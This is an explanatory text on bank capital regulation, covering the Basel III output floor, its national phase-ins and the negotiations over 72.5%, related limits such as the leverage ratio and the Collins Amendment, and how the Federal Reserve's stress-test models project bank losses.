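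The same choice comes up within a banking group, where the floor can apply only to the group's total or to each company as well. A group might own a mortgage bank, with RWA of 50 by its models and 100 by standardised methods, and a consumer lender that uses the standardised approach and has RWA of 100. The group's total is 150 and its floor is 145, so the floor does not bind. If the floor also applied to each company, the mortgage bank would have to use RWA of 72.5 instead of 50.

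Basel applies the floor only to the group as a whole. The EU also applies it to subsidiaries, although Arnal and Lannoo note that a member state may exempt a subsidiary whose parent is in the same country and meets the floor for the whole group. A floor at each level makes more sense when capital cannot move freely between countries, because a parent's surplus may not reach a foreign subsidiary's depositors in a crisis, but it removes the benefit of pooling across the group. Britain's proposals left out the subsidiaries of foreign banks because their parents should already face a floor at home. Forvis Mazars pointed out in *Output Floor* that these subsidiaries could then have an advantage over British competitors if the parent's country had a weaker floor or none.

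Under the Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements*, the floor percentage rises in yearly steps from 50% in January 2023 to 72.5% in January 2028. The Committee postponed the original dates by a year during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the EU is two years behind the postponed timetable. The bank in the example would have been unaffected in the first year, when its floor was 70. At 55% the floor reaches 77 and just binds, and at 70% it reaches 98. During the phase-in, a supervisor may limit the resulting increase in RWA to 25% of the bank's RWA before the floor, which would hold this bank at 95.

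### Earlier floors and the bargain over 72.5%

Basel II also had floors for the changeover to internal models. *The First Pillar*, part of the Basel Committee's 2004 rules, based them on the capital a bank would have needed under Basel I. In the first year, banks using the simpler version of the IRB approach could not go below 95% of that amount. The floor for all IRB banks was 90% in the second year and 80% in the third.

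The hypothetical bank from earlier, with £1 billion of mortgages and company loans, had RWA of £700 million under the 1988 weights and £320 million under its own. With the floor at 80%, it would have had to use £560 million, ignoring some adjustments for provisions. Such a floor limits how far a bank's capital can drop when the rules change, which reduces the effect of faults in both the new formula and the bank's estimates. But banks also had to keep applying the old rules just to calculate the floor, and the Basel Committee expected this to become impractical. In July 2009, after the crisis, the Committee nonetheless agreed to keep the floors beyond the end of the year.

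The United States went further and set its floor at 100%. Senator Susan Collins did not want the largest banks to gain an advantage by using internal models, which few small banks could afford. Her amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, now in the U.S. Code, makes the capital rules for banks in general a floor for the largest banks too. A large bank calculates its capital ratio both under those rules and with its internal models, then reports the lower ratio, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets out for CET1.

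However, the American standardised total leaves out operational risk and some derivatives risks that the modelled total includes, according to the Risk.net commentary *Has the Collins Amendment reached its endgame?* A bank with large operational risks could therefore have a modelled total above the floor, and at first most did. *We need to talk about Collins*, also from Risk.net, dates the first breach to the second quarter of 2015, when Wells Fargo's modelled total fell below its standardised one. Three more banks followed in 2017. By the end of 2021, the floor was binding on all eight of the largest US banks, and the gap between the two totals ranged from $658 million at State Street to $219 billion at Bank of America.

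In 2020, the Federal Reserve tightened the floor further by changing the capital buffers. Until then, banks had added a buffer of 2.5% of RWA to the minimum in both the standardised and modelled calculations. The Federal Reserve replaced it in the standardised calculation with the stress capital buffer, which is set from each bank's stress-test result and was typically 4–5%. With a CET1 minimum of 4.5% and a stress buffer of 4.5%, a bank needs capital equal to 9% of its standardised RWA or 7% of its modelled RWA, whichever is greater. Modelled RWA would have to be 29% larger than standardised RWA to determine the requirement. In March 2026, American regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with a single one for the largest banks, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026).

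These differences help explain countries' positions in the negotiations over the Basel III floor. The Federal Reserve argued for a strict floor, which it thought necessary to stop banks gaming the rules. US banks were already subject to the Collins Amendment, so a strict floor would presumably have changed little for them. European and Japanese banks relied on models much more, and their regulators warned that a high floor would penalise banks with many low-risk assets. Lenders in safe mortgage markets had the most to lose, because the gap between modelled and standardised risk weights is widest on low-risk mortgages.

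By October 2017, Europe wanted a 70% floor and the United States a 75% floor. Negotiators "split the difference", in the words of BusinessMirror's *Regulators seek Washington breakthrough in Basel talks*, which relied on people close to the talks. For the bank in the Committee's example, the choice was between a capital requirement of 7.84 and one of 8.40.

The negotiators had calculations of how each proposed percentage would affect banks, but neither side, as reported, based its case on an estimate of how far models understate risk. An analyst at Autonomous Research estimated that a floor of 72.5% would raise the RWA of Europe's 40 largest banks by 14%, and that a floor of 75% would raise it by 17%. François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Bank of France, rejected 75% because it would make the standardised approach the constraint for half of all international banks.

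Europe's acceptance of 72.5% would also depend on an American commitment to the new market-risk rules, according to *Basel heading for ‘rotten’ compromise, warns EU lawmaker*. The Committee's oversight body adopted the figure on 7 December 2017, after what American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* (2017) described as almost two years of often tense negotiations. Felix Hufeld, president of the German supervisor BaFin, called it "hardly the outcome Germany had been hoping for" but a compromise that everyone could live with. France had been the floor's firmest opponent, and *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported that a French supervisor was still pressing to change it.

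Calculation alone probably could not have settled the level of the floor. A regulator would need to know how much the standardised approach overstates the risk of honest banks with safe loans, and how much other banks understate theirs. It would then have to decide how much of the first error to accept in order to limit the second. The German loan study and TRIM give some idea of the size of the understatement, but that decision is a matter of judgement. The negotiated figure is defensible, but slightly higher or lower figures would have been about as defensible.

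### Other limits on models

The output floor lets a bank make any single estimate as low as it likes, provided its total risk-weighted assets are high enough. An input floor applies to each loan, even if the bank's other figures are cautious. For example, the minimum probability of default of 0.05% keeps the risk weight of a typical unsecured company loan from falling below 19.65%, assuming a loss given default (LGD) of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

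However, an input floor stops only extreme estimates. The German banks in the study by Behn and colleagues reported an average probability of default of 0.06% for their safest loans, but far more of those loans defaulted. A minimum of 0.05% would hardly have changed the banks' figure. It also would not stop a bank from reporting 0.5% for borrowers whose real probability of default is 1%. Many such estimates together could pull a bank's total down to the output floor, even though an input floor would not change any of them.

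The Committee decided that modelling some assets was not worth the risk, so its 2017 reforms bar banks from using the IRB approach for shares they own. Banks must also use the rulebook's LGD for loans to financial institutions, including other banks, and to the largest companies. A ban is useful when borrowers default too rarely for a supervisor to test a bank's estimates, and it works even at a bank far above the output floor. It does not affect loans that banks may still model, and banks still estimate the probability of default for financial institutions and large companies.

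All these limits rely on regulators' judgements about which assets are risky. If the standardised weight is too low, so is the output floor. Bonds of the highest-rated governments carry a standardised weight of zero, so a bank that owned nothing else would have no credit-risk floor.

The leverage ratio covers this case because it uses no risk weights. It divides Tier 1 capital by total exposures, and the Committee settled on a minimum of 3%. A bank with £1 billion of government bonds therefore needs £30 million of Tier 1 capital for them, however safe its regulator believes them to be. *Basel Committee Announces Higher Global Minimum Capital Standards* (The Global Treasurer, 2010) described the ratio as a backstop to the risk-based rules and reported that the Committee's oversight body had agreed in July 2010 to test the 3% figure in a later trial period. The 2017 agreement added a further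 requirement for the global banks whose failure would do the most damage, equal to half of their extra risk-based buffer, so a bank with an extra buffer of 2% has to keep its leverage ratio at 4% or more.

The table applies the limits on a bank's total to the hypothetical bank with £1 billion of loans. For simplicity, it uses the 1988 weights as the standardised weights throughout.

| Limit | Calculation | Capital required |
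|---|---|---|
| Bank's own models, no floor | 8% × £320m | £25.6m |
| Leverage ratio | 3% × £1,000m | £30.0m |
| Output floor | 8% × 72.5% × £700m | £40.6m |
| Basel II floor, final stage | 8% × 80% × £700m | £44.8m |
| Collins Amendment | 8% × £700m | £56.0m |

The leverage requirement is stricter than it looks here because only Tier 1 capital counts towards it, while a bank can meet part of the 8% requirement with lower-quality capital. The output floor is still the tighter of the two Basel III limits for this bank. If the bank sold its company loans and bought government bonds, its standardised RWA would fall to £300 million and the output floor would require £17.4 million of capital, less than the £30 million that the leverage ratio would still require.

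When the leverage ratio is the binding limit, a bank needs £300,000 more capital for every extra £10 million of assets, whatever their type. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes the complaint that capital requirements then no longer follow risk. A binding output floor weakens the link between capital and risk less, because the standardised weights it uses still vary by type of asset.

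## What the output floor has changed, and the dispute over keeping it

The Basel Committee agreed on a single floor of 72.5% in 2017, but nine years later the floor a bank faces depends on where it is based. Most countries that adopted the 72.5% floor are still phasing it in, and the United States plans not to impose a general floor.

### Who has a floor in December 2026

The table applies each jurisdiction's current percentage to the Basel Committee's example bank, whose RWA are 76 under its approved methods and 140 under standardised ones.

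| | Start | Floor in December 2026 | Full 72.5% | RWA of the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | 72.5% | January 2023 | 101.5 |
| Canada | 2023 | 67.5% | On hold | 94.5 |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | 65% | January 2028 | 91 |
| Japan | March 2024 | 60% | March 2029 | 84 |
| EU | January 2025 | 55% | January 2030 | 77 |
| UK | January 2027 | None yet | January 2030 | 76 |

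Australia's supervisor applied the full percentage from the start. Canada's supervisor began at 65%, moved to 67.5%, and in February 2025 paused further increases, promising banks at least two years' notice before resuming them. A month earlier, the Bank of England had postponed the British start by a year. Both authorities cited uncertainty about when other countries would adopt the standards.

The EU raises its output floor by five percentage points a year until 2029, but exceptions for particular loans will outlast the phase-in. Until the end of 2032, a bank may apply a standardised risk weight of 65%, instead of the usual 100%, to some loans to companies without an external credit rating. Member states may also allow lower weights on some mortgages. Arnal and Lannoo point out that EU law allows up to four more years of this relief after a review by the European Banking Authority (EBA),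 so some of it could last until the end of 2036.

These exceptions lower the standardised total but do not change the 72.5% rate. Once the floor is fully phased in and binding, a €100 loan to an unrated company adds €72.50 to the bank's RWA at the usual weight and €47.13 with the relief. A bank that made only such loans would in effect have a floor of 47%.

The relief for unrated companies also depends on one of the bank's own estimates, even though the standardised total is supposed to check those estimates. A company qualifies only if the bank puts its probability of default (PD) at 0.5% or less. A bank that lowers a borrower's PD from 0.51% to 0.50% cuts the loan's contribution to a binding floor by 35%. An understatement as large as the one the German loan study found would bring a company with a true PD of 0.6% under the limit.

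### The United States removes the models

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies proposed a single set of capital calculations for the largest banks, which Orrick defines as those with at least $700 billion in assets. The proposal would use standardised methods for loans and operational risk. *Basel III Endgame Trading and Capital Markets Impact 2026 Update* (2026), by the derivatives trade association ISDA, describes the removal of credit-risk models as a departure from other Basel jurisdictions.

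The proposal contains no general 72.5% floor, and European banks have cited this as a reason to relax their own. Arnal and Lannoo reject the comparison because a floor has little left to limit when a bank must use standardised methods for nearly everything.

American banks would also lose less than European banks by giving up their credit models, because under the Collins Amendment those models had already stopped reducing the largest banks' capital requirements.

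Banks could still use models for trading, but under tighter conditions. According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the standardised measure would become the default, and a bank could use a model only for a trading desk that had its supervisor's approval and passed quarterly tests. One test compares the profits and losses accounted for by the model with those the desk reports. Banks with less than $5 billion of trading business would be exempt from the market-risk rules; the threshold is now $1 billion.

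A floor would still matter for this part of the proposal, but Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* confirms that the 72.5% floor would not apply to it. In some cases, the standardised figure could even act as a cap. Suppose the standardised method puts a bank's trading risk at 10. If the bank's model gives 6, it could use 6, whereas a 72.5% floor on trading alone would require 7.25. If the model gives 14, the bank could ask its supervisor for permission to use 10. The bank would benefit from whichever method gave the lower figure, which is the reverse of what the Basel Committee intended. Arnal and Lannoo regard this as the most troubling feature of the American plan, especially for banks that concentrate on trading.

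ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimated that capital requirements would rise by about 89% if banks used the standardised approach for their whole trading portfolio, but by about 30% with the mix of models and standardised methods that supervisors currently approve. If both percentages start from the same base, the requirement under the mixed approach would be 69% of the standardised one, slightly below a 72.5% floor. ISDA, a trade association, was lobbying for lower requirements, so the 89% may be too high, which would overstate how much models reduce requirements.

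The plan as a whole would lower capital requirements, with a cut of 2.4% for the largest banks, according to Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026). Only one Federal Reserve governor voted against it. An earlier American proposal, from 2023, would have raised requirements for major banks by double-digit percentages, but it failed because Congress, the industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). At the Federal Reserve's meeting in March, a board member said that the rules adopted after the crisis had made banks substantially more resilient but that some of them might need recalibrating (*Open Board Meeting Transcript*, 2026).

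Very little of the reduction has to do with floors. Arnal and Lannoo attribute a substantial share of the usually quoted savings to two other changes. One lowers the surcharge on banks whose failure would threaten the world economy, and the other concerns the capital buffer based on stress tests, which the Federal Reserve (2026) reformed separately in September.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, cites an official notice of a board meeting on 10 December to vote on them. The largest banks would then have five years to phase in the new calculation.

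### What the floor has cost so far

For most banks, the output floor's effect is still a forecast. The EU's floor is set at 55%, so it binds only banks whose internal models cut their total risk-weighted assets by more than 45% compared with the standardised approach.

The EBA regularly calculates how the full rules would affect EU banks. According to Arnal and Lannoo's summary of the results, the floor and the new treatment of operational risk account for most of the increase in required capital, but the sector as a whole would have to find only a small amount of extra Tier 1 capital. The floor has a larger effect on individual banks that rely heavily on models.

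A small shortfall can understate the floor's effect, because it counts only banks that would fall below the new requirement. Suppose the example bank has capital of 10 and faces an 8% requirement. It has no shortfall under the full floor, but its spare capital drops from 3.92 to 1.88. Most banks want to stay some distance above the minimum, so it may well lend less or pay smaller dividends to rebuild its spare capital.

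The euro area's central banks told the European Commission in 2026 that they saw no evidence of capital requirements hampering banks' lending capacity. Their statement was about requirements in general, at a time when EU banks were well capitalised and, by the Commission's account, earning returns as high as before the financial crisis. It does not rule out that the floor reduces lending where modelled and standardised risk weights differ most.

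There is some reason to expect the floor to reduce lending to companies with low reported PDs. German banks lent more after they adopted internal models, most of all to these companies. If lower capital requirements drew banks towards them, a floor that raises those requirements should partly reverse that shift. However, the German result comes from a change that lowered requirements, and some of the lending it measured went to companies that were riskier than reported, so a reduction in that lending would be a benefit.

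The cost to a single borrower is easier to estimate. For an unrated company with a PD of 0.1%, the IRB formula gives a risk weight of about 26%, assuming an LGD of 40% and a maturity of 2.5 years. At a capital requirement of 13% of RWA, the bank needs capital equal to 3.4% of the loan. If the full floor binds, it needs 9.4%, or 6.1% with the EU's relief. If shareholders expect a return eight percentage points higher than lenders do, the floor adds about half a percentage point to the cost of the loan, or about a fifth of a point with the relief. The company would notice an increase of half a point, but the bank might spread the cost over all its customers, and shareholders might accept a lower return from a safer bank.

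Banks have known the EU's schedule for years, so some may already have sold loans or changed their prices in preparation. A study that tests for a sudden change in lending when the floor first binds could therefore miss much of the effect.

### Does it overcharge safe loans?

European banks' main objection is that standardised weights are too high for their safest assets, so a floor built on those weights makes their capital requirements too high as well. Suppose the correct weight for a portfolio of well-secured mortgages is 10% and the standardised weight is 25%. With a binding floor, the portfolio counts at 18.1%, and the bank needs 81% more capital for it than its risk justifies. Unrated companies raise a similar problem. Many sound European firms have never paid for a credit rating because they borrow from banks instead of selling bonds, and the standardised approach gives them all much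 the same weight.

Arnal and Lannoo reply that the EU's temporary relief already covers both kinds of loan, and that nobody has shown that the Basel weights are wrong. In their view, making the relief permanent without such evidence would lower the floor "by another name".

The German loan study strengthens the reply for companies, because banks understated risk most for the borrowers they considered safest. A regulator could hardly rely on such estimates to decide which unrated companies deserve a lower weight. A better test would use facts that the bank does not estimate, such as a company's debts relative to its profits.

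The objection is stronger for mortgages. Banks hold many thousands of them, and in some countries have decades of records showing very small losses. But even a long record may not include a housing crash as severe as the one capital is meant to cover, so low past losses are not enough to set the risk weight.

If a standardised weight is too high, the obvious remedy is to change it for every bank. Two lobby groups, the European Banking Federation and AFME, which represents banks active in Europe's financial markets, ask for something close to this. They want the relief written into the standardised approach itself. Small banks that have no models would then benefit too, which is fairer than relief for model users alone. But the change would permanently reduce capital across the whole banking system, so it should require much stronger evidence than a temporary exception.

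### Overlapping rules

Supervisors in Europe can set an extra capital requirement for an individual bank, known as Pillar 2, to cover risks that the general rules miss, such as unreliable models. If the floor then raises the same bank's total risk-weighted assets (RWA), the bank must hold extra capital twice for the same weakness.

The floor can also raise a Pillar 2 requirement set as a percentage of RWA, even if the bank's risk has not changed. For the example bank, a 2% requirement rises from 1.52 to 2.03 once the floor applies, unless the supervisor lowers the percentage. The banking federation argues that the floor, the leverage ratio and Pillar 2 together no longer strike the right balance.

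Arnal and Lannoo accept that double counting can happen and want supervisors to remove it from Pillar 2. This seems right, because a supervisor can look at one bank and subtract what the floor already covers. Lowering the floor instead would help every bank with low modelled figures, including those that have no Pillar 2 charge for their models and so no double counting to remove.

The leverage ratio is a weaker example of overlap because a bank has to meet the higher of the two requirements rather than their sum.

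Banks also complain that the EU applies the floor to subsidiaries as well as to the group. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) objects more broadly that cross-border groups must meet capital requirements at every level, which stops them from managing their resources centrally and discourages cross-border mergers. But a subsidiary's host country fears that the parent will keep its capital at home in a crisis. Arnal and Lannoo suggest dropping the subsidiary-level requirement only where the parent has backed the subsidiary with an enforceable guarantee and set aside collateral for it. The host country would then have a claim on particular assets instead of the separate buffer.

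### Competition with American banks

European banks say they cannot compete on equal terms with American banks for large companies and trading business if the United States relaxes its rules while the EU tightens its own. Whether that is true depends on how strict each side's rules were to begin with. The ECB has estimated that its largest banks would face stricter requirements under the existing American rules than under the EU's, mainly because the United States has a tougher surcharge for global banks and puts more limits on the use of banks' own models. For medium-sized banks, the American rules would be somewhat looser.

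The ECB has published few details of the data and method behind this estimate, and Arnal and Lannoo treat it as a guide to the direction of the gap, not its size. The estimate also compares the EU with American rules that are about to change. A 2.4% cut for the largest American banks would narrow the gap, but it is impossible to say whether the cut would close it without knowing how wide the gap was. Even the reported ratios are hard to compare because accounting rules for derivatives differ.

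The banks have a better argument in trading. The EU and the US will both keep models there, but only the US may let the standardised figure serve as a cap. The EU has responded by postponing its own market-risk rules until January 2027, and in April 2026 the Commission drafted temporary relief to soften them from then on. These measures at least address trading, where the difference arises, whereas cutting the floor for mortgages would not help EU banks compete with New York trading desks.

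### Keeping a floor under pressure

The Commission had planned to assess the competitiveness of EU banks in 2028, but brought the work forward after the industry pressed for simpler rules. Its 2026 consultation asked whether to extend the temporary relief or make it permanent, whether to apply the floor only to whole groups, and whether to raise the 72.5%, lower it or make it more sensitive to risk. At the time, the EU's floor stood at 55% and had not yet affected most banks.

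After this consultation, the Commission outlined proposals for the sector in a communication in July 2026. It found that the EU could adapt international standards better to European circumstances, and it wanted to move away from what it called an often highly risk-averse approach. It expected that measures to boost competitiveness would affect capital requirements, but insisted that banks must stay resilient. ECB supervisors had already warned governments against cutting requirements in the name of competitiveness.

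Arnal and Lannoo argue that the EU would lose its standing to demand faithful adoption from others if it weakened the floor, especially because it was among those that pushed hardest for a credible backstop. The history of the negotiations offers little support for that last point, since the Europeans had wanted a lower percentage than the Americans. Arnal and Lannoo also cite the Belgian-French bank Dexia, which passed an EU stress test in July 2011, only months before its rescue. The example shows that official figures can mislead, but it is less relevant to this floor, because Dexia depended on short-term borrowing and owned many government bonds, and a floor based on risk weights does little about either.

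Their point about reciprocity is stronger, and the delays support it. Britain and Canada held back because they were unsure what others would do, and the EU postponed its trading rules for the same reason. Each delay made sense for the country that chose it, since moving first puts domestic banks at a disadvantage, but together the delays left every country with less reason to go ahead. The Basel Committee cannot break this deadlock, because its standards are not binding until governments enact them.

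The EU has weakened the floor mostly through start dates, exceptions and standardised weights, where few people outside banking would notice the concessions. The 72.5% figure has not changed despite repeated lobbying since 2017, probably because it is a single public number and everyone would understand a cut. Even the banking federation puts less weight on reducing it than on its other requests. Judging how strict a floor is therefore requires checking the amount to which the percentage applies.

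Arnal and Lannoo expect more such requests, each defensible by itself, and propose five questions to ask about each. The first is whether the change would undermine the floor's purpose as a backstop, in which case the EU should reject it. This is a sensible first question, but banks and supervisors disagree on the answer. A bank that believes the mortgage weights are too high will say that correcting them leaves the backstop intact.

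Removing models, as the United States proposes for loans, does not end the lobbying either. Reuters' *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026) reported that when the consultation closed in June 2026, large American banks were still seeking changes to a plan that already aimed to reduce their requirements. But they now have to ask for lower risk weights in a published rulebook that also applies to their competitors and that others can contest, whereas a bank that understates its own estimates of default probability has to persuade only its supervisor.

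## How the Federal Reserve estimates bank losses with its own models

The output floor stops a bank's risk figure from falling too low, but it doesn't give the supervisor a better figure. The Federal Reserve produces one by regularly estimating how much capital each large American bank would lose in a severe recession. It uses data from the banks and models that its staff have built or chosen. With some exceptions, the banks don't provide any of the estimates. The result sets part of each bank's capital requirement.

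### From a crisis measure to a regular test

In early 2009, investors could not tell which of the big American banks were solvent, and few trusted the banks' own figures. The government responded with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), which tested the 19 largest banks against a recession worse than most forecasters expected. The banks sent in their own loss estimates, which supervisors compared across banks, checked against their own analysis and adjusted. In May the supervisors published the results for each bank. Together the banks could lose about $600 billion by the end of 2010, and ten of them needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital. The Treasury had promised capital to banks that could not raise it from investors, which made publishing bad news less dangerous.

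SCAP still started from the banks' numbers. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests permanent and required the Federal Reserve and large banks each to run their own. For some years the Federal Reserve used its results to decide whether to object to a bank's planned dividends and share buybacks. Since 2020 it has used them to help set the stress capital buffer instead.

Large banks in the lowest risk category no longer have to run their own stress tests alongside the Federal Reserve's (Federal Reserve, 2021). Other large banks still do, and supervisors use the results to judge how well a bank plans its capital, but the results do not set its capital buffer.

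The banks in the test have more than doubled their common equity ratios since 2009, adding over $1 trillion of capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Stress tests explain part of the increase, but minimum requirements rose in the same years, so the total does not measure the effect of the tests alone.

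### The data and the scenario

The test covers banks with at least $100 billion of assets. The biggest take it every year, and those in the lowest risk category generally take it every second year. Most of the data come from the FR Y-14 reports. Banks file details of individual mortgages and credit-card accounts every month, and details of their company loans, securities, trading positions and revenue every quarter. The Federal Reserve also buys data from credit bureaus, rating agencies and other firms.

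The Federal Reserve's staff then design a hypothetical recession, choosing a path for unemployment first and setting most of the other variables to fit it. They draw on American recessions since the Second World War. In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published with the results, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%. The economy shrinks by 4.6%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%.

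Unemployment also peaked at 10% in the 2025 scenario, but it started lower, so it rose further. The Federal Reserve does this deliberately, because adding the same number of points every time would make the scenario mildest when the economy was strongest, which is when banks are most tempted to run down their capital.

Banks with large trading operations also face a market shock, a sudden change in prices and interest rates. The Federal Reserve books the resulting losses in the first quarter of the test, so they reduce the bank's capital in every later quarter. It also assumes the bankruptcy of the trading partner whose failure would cost the bank most. This assumption applies to the same banks and to a few others that hold or process securities for clients. The shock used to specify more than 20,000 separate market movements. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reported a proposal to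 cut the number to about 2,300.

### The model for company loans

Twenty-one component models turn the scenario and the data into a capital ratio. The one for company loans is a good example, because it starts from the same quantities as the internal ratings-based (IRB) formula. The Federal Reserve's *Descriptions of Supervisory Models* gives the loss on a loan in quarter *t* as

Loss(t) = PD(t) × LGD(t) × EAD(t)

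where PD is the probability of default, LGD the loss given default, and EAD the exposure at default, meaning the amount the borrower will owe when it defaults. Unlike in the IRB approach, the Federal Reserve estimates the PD itself, and moves it quarter by quarter with the scenario.

The model first gives each borrower a starting PD. For a company with listed shares, it uses a company-specific estimate based on a link between a firm's value and its chance of default, much as in Merton's model. A private company has no share price, so the model uses the average PD for borrowers in the same industry, country and credit-rating category.

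Next, the PD follows the economy:

ΔPD(t) = f(Z(t))

ΔPD is the change in PD from one quarter to the next, and Z stands for changes in variables such as unemployment, economic growth and the extra interest that weaker companies pay on their bonds. The function f is fitted statistically to past data, with separate versions for different industries, rating categories and countries.

Loss given default (LGD) starts from a value that depends mainly on whether the loan is secured and which of the bank's business lines made it. It then rises and falls with the probability of default (PD), since lenders recover less when many companies are failing.

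For an ordinary loan, EAD is the balance outstanding. A credit line needs more care, because companies in trouble tend to draw on it before they default. The model uses

EAD = OB + LEQ × (C − OB)

where OB is the balance already drawn, C is the limit, and LEQ is the share of the unused part that a failing company is likely to draw. The Federal Reserve takes LEQ from the record of large American credit lines that defaulted.

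Suppose, using invented values, that a company has drawn $40 million of a $100 million credit line and LEQ is 50%. EAD is then $70 million. With a PD of 0.5% a quarter and an LGD of 40%, the expected loss is $140,000 a quarter. If the recession raises the PD to 1.5% and the LGD to 45%, the expected loss in that quarter becomes about $473,000. The model repeats the calculation for every loan and quarter and adds up the results.

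One input, the rating category of a private company, is less independent of the bank than the rest. It comes from the bank's internal rating, which the Federal Reserve translates to a common scale, so a bank that rates such a borrower too generously puts it in a safer group. If that lowered the starting PD in the example from 0.5% to 0.3%, and the recession still added one percentage point, the loss in the bad quarter would fall by 13%.

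This gives banks much less discretion than the IRB approach does. The bank picks a grade, but the Federal Reserve decides which PD goes with that grade and how much a recession raises the PD. The grade can still include the same kind of judgement about new customers that may have lowered PDs in the German loan study.

The household models are harder for a bank to influence. For credit cards, the probability of default depends on unemployment and on facts about the customer, such as credit score, credit limit, payment record and balance. The bank reports these customer facts, but a credit bureau determines the score, and an examiner can check a missed payment against the account. Loss given default is a fixed percentage based on industry records.

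### Trading losses and revenue

The Federal Reserve relies more on the banks' own estimates for trading losses. A large bank may own hundreds of thousands of contracts whose value depends on many prices at once. The Federal Reserve applies the market shock to the positions the bank reports and to estimates, from the bank's own models, of how much their value changes when a price moves, rather than revaluing each contract from scratch. Its policy statement allows it to use bank estimates where it cannot build a suitable model itself, and its staff then monitor the estimates through examinations or by comparing them with other figures.

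A second weakness is that the test measures trading positions on a single date. In 2025 some banks' trading losses improved substantially because of what the Federal Reserve (2025) called atypical client behaviour in early October 2024, when it measured their positions. The result can therefore be unrepresentative even if banks report accurately.

A bank's revenue matters as much as its losses, because ordinary earnings absorb losses before capital does. The Federal Reserve projects 23 kinds of income and expense. For most of them, the model combines the bank's average over the past four quarters, its typical level over a longer period, and scenario variables such as interest rates. The Federal Reserve usually ignores a bank's individual history, but it uses that history here because it found that a bank's own record predicts its revenue better than the industry's record does.

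As a result, a bank that has just had a good year looks safer in the test. Strong recent profits were the other main reason for the mild results in 2025, and higher interest income again raised projected capital in 2026. This is partly justified, because a more profitable bank can absorb more losses. But profits are usually highest late in a boom, and the models then project part of those high profits into the hypothetical recession.

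### The path of capital

For the 32 banks in the 2026 test, the arithmetic over nine quarters was as follows.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Interest income, after interest paid | 1,270 |
| Fees and other income | 995 |
| Running costs, fines and fraud | −1,546 |
| Revenue before losses | 719 |
| Provisions for bad loans | −635 |
| Trading and counterparty losses | −37 |
| Losses on securities and other items | −46 |
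| Profit before tax | 1 |

The banks as a group break even over the whole period, but their capital ratio falls before recovering, partly because provisions come before the losses they cover. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework* explains that at the end of every quarter, each bank must have enough set aside to cover the next four quarters of loan losses. The models therefore project loan losses for 13 quarters, even though the test lasts nine. As a result, much of the recession's cost reduces capital early, along with the market shock, while revenue keeps coming in until the end. In 2026 the combined CET1 ratio started at 12.8%, fell to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter, and recovered to 12.7% by the ninth. On risk-weighted assets (RWA) of $12.6 trillion, the drop to the lowest point equals about $200 billion.

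Two choices keep the ratio from looking better than it should. The Federal Reserve generally assumes that a bank maintains its assets throughout the recession, so a bank cannot pass by planning to stop lending, or "shrink to health". It also calculates RWA, the ratio's denominator, with the standardised approach, so a bank's internal models cannot raise the ratio by lowering RWA.

Different banks lose capital for different reasons, as a few of the 2026 results show.

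| | Starting CET1 ratio | Lowest CET1 ratio | Revenue before losses | Provisions for bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 10.5% | 9.7% | $41.9bn | $30.4bn |
| Capital One | 14.3% | 11.0% | $64.8bn | $78.3bn |
| First Citizens | 11.2% | 6.7% | $6.5bn | $14.5bn |
| JPMorgan Chase | 14.6% | 12.6% | $118.6bn | $95.0bn |
| Charles Schwab | 30.4% | 32.2% | $17.4bn | $1.7bn |

American Express loses 11.8% of its loans in the scenario, well above the average of 6.9%, but its capital ratio drops by less than a percentage point because its revenue more than covers the losses. An error in the revenue model could therefore matter more to American Express than a fairly large error in its projected loan losses. Capital One also lends heavily on credit cards, but its losses exceed its revenue by more than $13 billion. Charles Schwab, which makes few risky loans, ends every quarter of the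 recession with a higher ratio than it had at the start.

### Keeping the estimate independent

The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) lists seven principles for its models, including independence from the banks, which comes first, and comparability of results. The Fed pursues both mainly by using one model for the whole industry. Staff fit each loan model to data from many banks, so two banks with the same loans get the same projected losses. The model does not assume that a bank's unusually low past losses will continue.

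The Federal Reserve also generally refuses to adjust a result for one bank, so a bank that wants a lower figure has to argue for a change to the model used for all banks. Such arguments can succeed. After Morgan Stanley asked for a review of its 2025 result, the Federal Reserve decided to recalculate the bank's capital buffer, then made corresponding changes to two models for every bank in the 2026 test. One change lowered the losses it assumed on certain loans. The other excluded governments that banks rate highly from counting as a bank's largest trading partner. If banks rate a government differently, the Federal Reserve uses the median rating, which limits any one bank's influence.

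Uniform models ignore some real differences between loans. In the 2025 version, a mortgage in a state where lenders must go to court to repossess a house produced a higher loss than an identical mortgage elsewhere, because repossession takes longer. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) would treat the two alike, because the classification of states is sometimes ambiguous and could give similar loans different losses. It would also apply the same national fall in house prices everywhere, since the regions hit hardest vary from one recession to the next. These reasons are sensible, but quick repossession does reduce losses, and a bank that lends where courts are slow would no longer need more capital to cover the difference.

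Missing data are a problem for any supervisor that relies on banks' reports, because the banks with the worst loans have the most reason to report them badly. When a bank's data are too poor for a model to use, even after the bank has resubmitted them, the Federal Reserve gives that portfolio a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of its estimates for other banks. A bank with average loans but poor data therefore gets a much higher loss estimate than it would with good data. For poor revenue data, the Federal Reserve uses a low rate, such as the 10th percentile.

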